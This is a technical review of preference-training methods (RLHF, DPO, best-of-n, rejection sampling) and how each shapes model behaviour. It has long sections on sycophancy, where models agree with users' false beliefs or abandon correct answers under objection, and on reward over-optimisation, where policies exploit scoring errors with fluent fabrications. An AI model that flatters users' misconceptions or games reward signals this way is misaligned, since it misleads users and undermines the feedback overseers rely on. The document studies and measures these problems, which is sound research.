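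The researchers first trained the 8-billion-parameter student to imitate a larger model's explanations. In the rejection-sampling stage, the student generated eight solutions per training reaction and was trained on the correct ones. For the DPO stage it generated 16 more, and the researchers paired a correct solution with the wrong one whose product looked most similar. They added a term to the DPO loss that keeps the correct solution's probability from falling. Another run skipped the rejection-sampling stage.

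| Training after imitation | Accuracy | Accuracy with stricter scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.0% | 26.2% |
| DPO only | 37.1% | 31.5% |
| Rejection sampling only | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Rejection sampling, then DPO | 42.8% | 34.9% |

The stricter scoring counts an answer only if the model has first marked the end of its reasoning. Under this rule, rejection sampling still adds about eight points, but the further gain from DPO shrinks to 0.4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The gain shrinks because the model left its reasoning unclosed more often after DPO, in 18.5% of answers compared with 10.5% after rejection sampling. The DPO labels recorded only whether the product was right, so they did not penalize unclosed reasoning.

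The rejection-sampling stage updated all the model's parameters, while DPO updated a small added set, so the order of the two middle rows does not prove that rejection sampling is the better method. A second round of rejection sampling in place of DPO would have shown whether the final gain depended on the rejected answers or only on more training with fresh samples.

A 27-billion-parameter student reached 79.0% after the same imitation stage and 79.6% after the full sequence, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This model already solved 85.8% of its training samples, compared with 16.6% for the smaller model, so few reactions had a mix of right and wrong answers to learn from.

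Aneesh and colleagues' result weakens one conclusion from 2024. In Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, iterated DPO made every size of model worse, which suggested that DPO couldn't use near-perfect feedback on hard problems. In the chemistry experiment it could, even without rejection sampling first. The extra term that protects correct answers may be the reason, as may the switch to the model's own correct solutions. (Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution whenever the model found none.)

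### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model scores some responses incorrectly, and training favours high scores whether or not they are correct. Over-optimisation occurs when scores keep rising while the quality they are meant to measure falls. According to Raheja and Pochhi, true quality usually rises, peaks and then declines as the policy moves away from the reference model.

A small example shows how this can happen and why the target policy affects when it does. Suppose the reference model writes a weak answer 69% of the time, a good answer 30%, and a fluent fabrication 1%. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

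| Target policy | Fabrications | Average score | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 16% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| RLHF, β = 0.25 | 64% | 1.62 | −0.29 |
| Best-of-4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-64 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.05 |

Best-of-n does better here even when both methods move about the same distance from the reference model. Best-of-16 moves 1.27 nats, and RLHF moves about as far with β = 0.37, where it writes fabrications 30% of the time and has an average true value of only 0.30. But this advantage depends on the error being large, because best-of-n ignores score sizes. If the fabrication scored 1.1 instead of 2, RLHF at the same β would write it about 4% of the time, while best-of-16 would still write it 15% of the time.

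DPO's implicit scores can overrate responses in the same way. Xu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, any policy PPO could reach by exploiting a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

Different abilities peak at different points in training. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept improving while scores on school mathematics and precise instruction following fell. PPO also worked with a weaker KL penalty when it used the larger reward model, as one would expect if that model had fewer errors for the policy to exploit. These effects come from errors in the reward scores and from the strength of optimisation. The Bradley-Terry model matters mainly because it determines how large a given error will be.

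### Trained models still rank pairs wrongly

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that preference training often doesn't make preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability. On a validation set with several human judgements per pair, Gemma 7B IT, Llama 2 7B Chat and two DPO models all scored between 40% and 42%.

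Scores fall below 50% partly because preferred responses are usually longer, and each additional token multiplies a response's probability by another number below 1. With an average over tokens instead, the four models scored 53% or 54%, still close to guessing.

Chen and colleagues compared this with the accuracy of the ideal policy, the target that RLHF and DPO share. Even this policy keeps the reference model's wrong ranking of two responses if that model favours the wrong one strongly enough. Its median accuracy over a range of β values was between 93% and 99% for the four models.

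These figures are probably too high, because a few raters will often agree by chance, and the calculation then counts their preference as certain. But the shortfall is so large that training must account for much of it. A likely reason is that DPO's updates weaken before the preferred response becomes the more likely one, as described earlier. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of the two responses.

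A model with low ranking accuracy can still give users good answers, because ranking accuracy only measures how the model ranks two existing responses. Chen and colleagues report that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, while the policy is near the reference model, and then move in opposite directions.

### Variety and unfamiliar prompts

Raising the probability of high-scored responses lowers the probability of all others, so the model's responses become less varied. Raheja and Pochhi attribute this to a KL penalty that is too strong, but their own theorem implies that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy produces only a single response. The preference assumption also has some effect on variety. In the birthday toast example, RLHF can preserve a narrow split that best-of-n nearly erases.

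In the chemistry experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy, measured by repeated sampling, rose by about 13 points between the imitation stage and the end of DPO. The share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about four points. In eight of ten reaction classes, taking the most common of nine answers from the earlier model was at least as accurate as taking one answer from the final model. Self-training mostly made the model more consistent at finding answers it could already reach. The resulting loss of variety is welcome in chemistry, where only the recorded product counts as correct, but less so when a user asks for ideas.

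PPO can train on unlabelled prompts unlike those in the comparisons, which can help or hurt. DPO can't use unlabelled prompts, so it gets neither effect. When Ivison and colleagues gave PPO unlabelled school mathematics problems and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to as much as 62%. With the smaller reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts. In the Llama 3 follow-up, adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture cut the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9.

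### Longer answers

Longer answers come partly from annotators' choices. If people usually choose the longer response, a reward model will learn to give longer responses higher scores, and DPO will make the model more likely to produce them. It's hard to call this an error without knowing whether the extra text was useful.

DPO may also favor longer answers because its implicit score adds up log-ratios over tokens. Raising every token's probability by 2.5% gives a 200-token answer a gain of 4.9 nats and a 400-token answer 9.9 nats. When the chosen response is longer, a small uniform increase in its token probabilities therefore quickly widens the gap between its score and the rejected response's. SimPO, a variant that Raheja and Pochhi describe, averages over tokens instead. It also removes the reference model and adds a margin, so comparing it with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of length.

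Gui and colleagues found that DPO nearly doubled response length while best-of-n hardly changed it, even though the same reward model ranked the samples. This shows that the training method affects the result. The Bradley-Terry model alone can't explain the difference, because it makes no assumption about length.

### Findings and likely causes

| Finding | Best-supported cause | Role of the preference assumption |
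| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO does slightly better than DPO on the same pairs | Fresh samples; tuning can reverse the result | Unlikely, since both fit Bradley-Terry |
| Changing the dataset matters more than changing PPO for DPO | Quality of the chosen responses and how the judge was asked | Not isolated |
| DPO can favour responses outside the data | Poor coverage in a fixed dataset | None needed |
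| Training on winners sometimes nearly matches DPO | Winners from other models leave more to imitate | None needed |
| Rejection sampling improves a weak chemistry model, but not a strong one | How many problems have both right and wrong samples | None, because the labels record correctness |
| Scores rise while quality falls | Errors in the scores, combined with strong optimisation | Partial: score sizes affect RLHF and DPO, order affects best-of-n |
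| Trained models rank many pairs wrongly | The reference model's order and weakening updates | Small, since RLHF and DPO share the same ideal |
| Answers become less varied | Optimisation strength | Partial: it determines how a narrow majority counts |
| Answers become longer | Length in the chosen responses, and probably DPO's sum over tokens | Small |

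## How does a bias in the comparisons become sycophancy under each method?

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If annotators favour agreement, agreeing answers will get higher fitted scores, and any of the three methods can then amplify the bias. RLHF and DPO share a target policy in which a few agreeing answers with very high scores can receive most of the probability. Under best-of-n selection, the effect depends only on how often agreeing answers rank near the top.

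### Do annotators favour agreement?

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. One response agrees, and another explains that muscle can't become fat. An annotator may prefer the first because it is friendlier, or because they share the user's belief.

The evidence cited most often is from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which used 23 features to describe response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which response annotators chose. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Annotators also preferred truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

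*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later audited Anthropic's comparisons, Chatbot Arena and a dataset called Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy (a broader category that includes flattering a user's self-image) in preferred responses across four datasets. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports user studies in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher quality and were more willing to use them again.

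A small β magnifies even a small bias. If the reference model agrees half the time and β = 0.1, a 52% preference for agreement produces an RLHF target policy that agrees 69% of the time.

### From choices to scores

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when annotators' bias carries over into the reward. This depends on the log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, averaged over the pairs of such responses that the reference model would produce. If Bradley-Terry holds, this average equals the mean score of agreeing responses minus the mean score of correcting ones.

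Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so crude that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning, and so the average score gap, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09.

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, the scores still favour agreement when the bias is large compared with the error of the fit. For example, if all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average, the scores favour agreement when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response are above 0.22, or about a 56% preference.

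Balancing the prompts politically would not remove this bias, because it favours whatever the user believes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, as Llama 2's annotators did, since someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They don't test this, but anyone already collecting comparisons could do so easily.

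More labels don't help either if the errors are in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about stress and fatigue. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 45% of the time when rested and 80% when exhausted, and are exhausted for 30% of their judgements. The pooled rate is 55.5% however many judgements the developer buys. If shared working conditions affect all annotators alike, checking whether they agree with one another won't reveal the bias. The paper proposes an audit but reports no results, so exhaustion is only a hypothesized source of such a bias.

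### When training amplifies the bias

Let g(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. RLHF's target policy weights each of the reference model's responses by exp(r/β), so its rate of agreement is the average of g × exp(r/β) divided by the average of exp(r/β), which is Z. Subtracting the reference model's own rate gives

change under RLHF = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where the covariance is over the reference model's responses. Agreement therefore increases exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL strength used here.)

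Best-of-n uses the weight n Q^(n−1) instead, where Q is a response's reward quantile, as derived earlier. If no two responses tie,

change under best-of-n = n Cov( g, Q^(n−1) ).

The same formulas apply to any behaviour someone can label, such as refusing or hedging. If the reference model almost always corrects the user on some topic, g hardly varies, so mild optimisation has little to amplify.

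When β is large, only mean scores matter, so RLHF increases agreement if agreeing responses have the higher mean. As β shrinks, the highest scores increasingly dominate exp(r/β), and the direction of the change can reverse.

### Plain and charming agreement

Suppose that when a user states a false belief, the reference model corrects them 50% of the time (reward 1), agrees plainly 45% of the time (reward 0), and agrees charmingly 5% of the time (reward 4).

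| Target policy | KL divergence (nats) | Charming agreement | All agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| RLHF, β = 4 | 0.04 | 11% | 48% |
| RLHF, β = 1.44 | 0.48 | 36% | 56% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 1.19 | 60% | 70% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.48 | 19% | 23% |
| Best-of-14 | 1.18 | 51% | 51% |

RLHF with β = 1 raises agreement from 50% to 70%, while best-of-4 cuts it to 23%. Part of this 47-point difference comes from stronger optimisation, since RLHF has moved more than twice as far from the reference model. At equal distances the difference shrinks to 33 points (at 0.48 nats) or 19 (at about 1.2 nats). The rest arises because RLHF uses the size of the reward, while best-of-n uses only the ranking. The charming answers score 3 points more than corrections, so RLHF gives them about 20 times the weight. As with the fluent fabrications in the previous section, best-of-14's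 advantage depends on the top answers scoring far above the others.

(The table breaks ties within each group at random. If answers of the same kind differed slightly in score, best-of-n would also sort them, which adds to its KL divergence. The match for RLHF with β = 1 would then be best-of-8, which agrees 34% of the time.)

Annotators can produce these rewards even if they usually prefer corrections to agreement. Under Bradley-Terry, the rewards mean that annotators prefer a correction to plain agreement 73% of the time and charming agreement to a correction 95% of the time. Over random pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, annotators choose agreement only 34% of the time, so an audit that reported only this average would show no overall preference for agreement. Yet the policy trained on their choices agrees 70% of the time.

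Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can mislead a developer in a different way, because agreement can fall at first and then rise. One perfect round of best-of-4 cuts agreement to 23%, mostly by removing plain agreement. A second round amounts to best-of-16 and raises it to 56%, and a third raises it to 96%, as charming agreement replaces corrections.

Under the conditions in which DPO shares RLHF's target policy, it would also reach 70%.

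### Rewards measured on real prompts

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar datasets, and added a user who suggests an answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

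The agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and a lower average on the rest. The share was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The instructions may have changed more than whether the responses agreed with the user. A response written to support someone is probably warmer and more confident, and the researchers acknowledge that reward models may score that style higher whatever the content. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy, such as a template in which the user suggests the correct answer and a sample prompt that asks for the model's favourite colour.

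Next they split the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and applied best-of-n to a different model's responses. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is only modest support for the theory, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The result mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's responses to another's.

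The researchers also compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, but it was an existing public model, so the experiment doesn't link the increase in sycophancy to the rewards they had measured.

### Direct measurements of DPO

The theory covers DPO only through the target it shares with RLHF, and Shapira and colleagues ran no DPO experiments. Others have measured DPO's effect on sycophancy, and their results depend heavily on the data.

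*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest increase. The study tested OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its checkpoints and training data. The model first answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, then the user objected, sometimes mildly ("Are you sure?") and sometimes forcefully. Across 1,000 questions and 11 objections, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

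This bias came from the models that wrote the responses, not from annotators. In nearly half of the DPO pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the theory that the student learns from the difference in quality. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A student trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

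Misspecification is a poor explanation for this, because Bradley-Terry holds automatically when all winners come from one source and all losers come independently from another. The best-fitting scores are then the log-ratio of the two teachers' probabilities, so the student learns whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including its tendency to give in.

The covariance conditions don't explain it either, at least not from the visible content of the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a stance the user had expressed. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. On that evidence, DPO should have made the model less sycophantic.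 But the conditions apply to prompts with known scores, and here a behaviour carried over to conversations unlike almost anything in the training set. Blank and colleagues also removed the 60,000 examples they most suspected of causing the sycophancy, but this did not reduce it.

The choice of loss made little difference. Six other losses, including KTO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. KTO assumes a different model of how people value responses, so the rule connecting choices to scores is unlikely to be the cause of the increase. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the contrast with the rejected responses.

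Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reach a more favourable verdict on preference training. They tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine combinations, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and supervised fine-tuning had usually established most of the final level already. Only one of the benchmarks, SycEval, matches the definition used here. It counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects:

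| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% |

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found a slight fall for Tülu 3's official DPO stage. When they retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models, its rate more than doubled. OLMo 3, whose official data includes such pairs, accounts for three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues found. OLMo 3's increase still differs greatly between the two tests (20 points in one and 3 in the other), and the reason is unclear. SycEval's objections escalate to arguments and citations, so the model already gave way often before DPO.

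High sycophancy before preference training doesn't contradict the covariance result, which concerns only the change from the starting model. Annotators may also have contributed to this earlier sycophancy indirectly, because models already trained on preferences wrote much of the supervised data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. None of their three models used a separate reward model fitted to human choices in the preference stage, so their results provide little evidence about reward-model RLHF.

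### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy closest to RLHF's usual target that is no more sycophantic than the reference model, and prove that the right penalty for a prompt is

λ = β log( average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses / average among correcting responses ),

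or zero if this is negative. In the example with β = 1, the averages are 6.36 and 2.72, so λ is 0.85. Subtracting it returns agreement from 70% to exactly 50%.

The corrected policy's false answers are no more common, but they have become more persuasive, because the policy now agrees charmingly 43% of the time, up from 5%. The method also allows the reference model's rate of sycophancy. For Tülu 3, this would have let the policy abandon half of its correct answers under pressure.

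The same penalty has no effect on best-of-4, because charming answers still rank first and plain agreement still ranks last. The penalty would have to exceed 3 to change the order usefully, and agreement would then fall to 6%. DPO has no separate reward to correct, but a developer could get the same target by adding λ to the implicit score gap when only the chosen response agrees with the false belief, and subtracting λ when only the rejected one does. Shapira and colleagues don't consider this.

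All of these versions must detect both that the user is wrong and that the response endorses the error. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting an agreement signal read from the reward model's internal activations. It is unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefit of preference training than a cruder one.

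### Training for consistency

Consistency training does not use annotators' preferences. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question that gave no hint of the user's opinion. They then fine-tuned it to give the same answer when the prompt included a user's preference for a wrong option. A second version trained the model to produce the same internal activations on both prompts, rather than the same answer.

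Both versions made Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic, by similar amounts, and the text version didn't lower accuracy on ordinary questions. As a baseline, the researchers also ran DPO with the model's answer to the plain prompt as the chosen response and its answer to the opinionated prompt as the rejected one. This was very effective on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but did worst of the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. DPO can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on which responses are chosen and which are rejected.

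A model trained this way gives the answer it would have given without the hint, even when that answer is wrong. Users in these tests always suggested a wrong answer, so the results don't show whether the trained model would still accept a valid correction. The training also doesn't fix a biased reward model, so a later round of RLHF with that model could bring the sycophancy back.

Sycophancy about personal decisions is harder to train away because there is often no correct answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a baseline in which Qwen3-8B was trained with DPO to endorse users' actions about as often as human advisers do. The training statistics showed that the model was learning its preference pairs, but its endorsement rate on open-ended questions still missed the target.

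## What can be traced in deployed models?

When a developer releases versions of a model from before and after a training stage, outsiders can trace a change in behaviour to that stage. They can rarely tell whether the algorithm caused the change, because each stage also brings new data and often a new source of reward. Many recent models are trained on preferences that don't come from people.

### Published recipes

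| Model | Training after pretraining, in order | Where the preferences or rewards came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Supervised fine-tuning, reward model, PPO | Contractors' rankings |
| Llama 2 chat (2023) | Supervised fine-tuning, rounds of rejection sampling, then PPO | Annotators' comparisons |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed by DPO | Annotators' comparisons |
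| Tülu 3 (2024) | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | A language-model judge, then automatic checks |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Larger models preferred to smaller ones, a language-model judge, then automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distillation into one model | Automatic checks and a model judging by written criteria |

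Only InstructGPT relies mostly on one of the three methods. Llama 2 and Llama 3 each combine two, so we cannot tell from the finished model's behaviour what effect each method had.

The final stage of DeepSeek-V4 doesn't fit any of the three. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialists for different domains, then using on-policy distillation in place of the previous version's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on them. It therefore picks up the teachers' preferences without receiving a preference score. Smaller models in the Qwen 3 series also learned from a larger one, and *Olmo 3* (2025) suggests this is the main reason they know more facts than the OLMo 3 models.

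OpenAI discloses less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The account doesn't name the reinforcement-learning algorithm or give the signals' weights. For big launches, OpenAI also publishes system cards, which it describes as reports of safety testing. Test results can reveal a behaviour but not which reward or loss produced it.

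### When no person compares the answers

The DPO data for OLMo 3's Instruct model contain about 260,000 pairs. Nearly half are the Qwen pairs described in the previous section, in which the larger model's answer is always labelled as preferred without anyone judging either answer. According to Blank and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 open models for another 125,000 pairs. The remaining 10,000 are synthetic multi-turn conversations.

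DPO still fits the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs. The fit no longer depends on whether human annotators follow that model, but it now matters whether GPT-4.1's judgments, or the difference between a large and a small model, are a good substitute for what people want.

For tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek-V4's developers have replaced conventional reward models with a language model that judges answers against rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer. The same network writes and judges the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. The developers say this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

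A rubric can avoid treating agreement among annotators as a measure of value. If it gives three points for the right dose of a medicine and one for a warm tone, their relative weight is explicit and doesn't depend on how often people notice each quality. But someone still has to choose the weights, and training still averages the points as amounts of value. If the same network writes and grades the answers, it may also make the same error in both roles. For example, a model that shares a user's misconception could write an answthat agrees with it, then give that answer full marks for accuracy.

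Automatic checks that give a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 need no model of human choice, because the average reward is the probability of being correct. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, using one method in 15% of its answers and another in 5%. With β = 0.5, the target policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4, and is correct 65% of the time. It still uses the two methods in a ratio of three to one.

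Without a KL penalty, the objective does not reward keeping both methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that OLMo 3's reinforcement-learning stage has no KL penalty. The variety of the model's answers therefore depends on how training happens to proceed.

### Giving in to objections

Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's rise in sycophancy at the DPO stage, described in the previous section, persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Sycophancy rose less than half as much when training used only the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged.

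DPO has the opposite effect in some other models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five model lines, each starting from a pretrained base. They asked multiple-choice questions and read each option's probability directly. This let them separate how strongly a suggestion affected a model from how firmly the model held its answer.

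They define the gap as the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push as how much a suggestion reduces that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, which is a gap of 1.1. A push of 2 changes its answer. If the probabilities are 90% and 5%, the gap is 2.9 and the same push leaves the answer unchanged. The second model appears less sycophantic, even though the suggestion reduced its gap by the same amount.

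Post-training widened the top-ranked option's lead over the second-ranked option by a factor of roughly two to twenty. Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong, and the later training stages mostly kept this order. A model can therefore change its answers less often simply because it has become more confident.

The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers given with equal confidence. When the user instead named a wrong option in the second turn, the later checkpoints adopted it for 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52%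 when the same sentence came before the question.

In Tülu 3, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning gave in most often to the bare objection, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage. The decrease in Tülu 3 looks fairly secure because Blank and colleagues and Yang and colleagues got matching results with other questions and objections. But since the rate fell after DPO in one model and rose in the other, the use of DPO in a recipe is weak evidence about a model's sycophancy. Yao and colleagues say their study cannot identify which ingredient of a recipe is responsible.

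### Agreeing with opinions

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models side with a user's stated opinion on philosophy, politics and language research. A model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50%.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
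| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

OLMo 3's largest rise, nearly 12 points, came from reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Those rewards didn't come from human comparisons, so annotators' preference for agreement cannot be the direct cause of the rise. Tülu 3's largest rise came during supervised fine-tuning. Most of SmolLM3's rise came earlier, in an extra round of training between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

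Yang and colleagues looked for the training data that might be responsible. They identified a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning exposes models to more sycophancy overall than preference training does.

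Comparing total exposure is misleading for DPO, which learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones on average in all three families. The evidence for the direction is also weaker for OLMo 3. Subtracting the direction from the model's activations lowered a judge's sycophancy score by 11 points out of 100, but adding it raised the score by only 0.8, with a standard error of 3.4.

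### Which questions a model gives in on

A model's average rate of sycophancy can stay the same while the questions on which it gives in change. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They gave each model a short moral story, inserted a verdict as if the model had written it, and had the user reply with an opinion, a challenge or a neutral remark. The neutral remark serves as a control because models also change their verdicts when nobody objects. OLMo 3 did so 46% of the time at one point in its pretraining.

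In most model lines, models already gave in to pressure before supervised fine-tuning. When instruction data entered OLMo 3's training, shortly before base training ended, the extra rate at which a contrary opinion changed the model's verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. Across 29 lines, this rate typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base and finished models.

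This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models resist objections. But Yao and colleagues challenged the models' own correct answers, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts that someone else had inserted. There is less reason to expect a base model to defend an inserted verdict. The two studies also used different questions and kinds of pressure.

Huang and Cai then tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the stories on which a finished model gives in to pressure, after accounting for how its verdicts change without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own checkpoint after DPO removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. For OLMo 3's Instruct version, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning removed 53% and the one after DPO removed 92%. For its Think version, which writes out its reasoning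 before answering, the figures were 89% and 91%, so the pattern of giving in was nearly complete before DPO.

DPO can thus affect where a model is vulnerable more than its effect on the average suggests. An auditor also cannot safely rely on tests of another model built from the same base. Huang and Cai used Tülu 3 70B's own preceding stage and another such model to pick out the stories on which Tülu 3 70B would give in most. Picks based on the preceding stage were right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for those based on the other model.

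### Variety, safety and factual recall

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in three versions of OLMo 3 7B by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and comparing numerical representations of the text to calculate how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
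| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | Single stage | 93% |

The loss of variety attributed to DPO is almost six times as large in Instruct as in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the fine-tuning data. Two teacher models wrote Think's fine-tuning answers, and learning to imitate them left the model with little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct's fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources. However, its fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint and restored some of the lost variety, so the two versions don't provide independent tests of DPO. They also used different DPO data.

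RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, shows that this kind of training needn't reduce variety much. But RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because training changed the model less. On story writing, its answers beat the base model's only about half the time, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. But on a test of following precise instructions, Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the drop remained when they looked only at correct answers. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a related loss in Tülu 3.1. On competition mathematics, the model after reinforcement learning was more likely than the DPO model to find a correct answer within 16 attempts, but less likely within 256.

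The developers' scores for OLMo 3 Think 32B show that later training can undo what DPO gained:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
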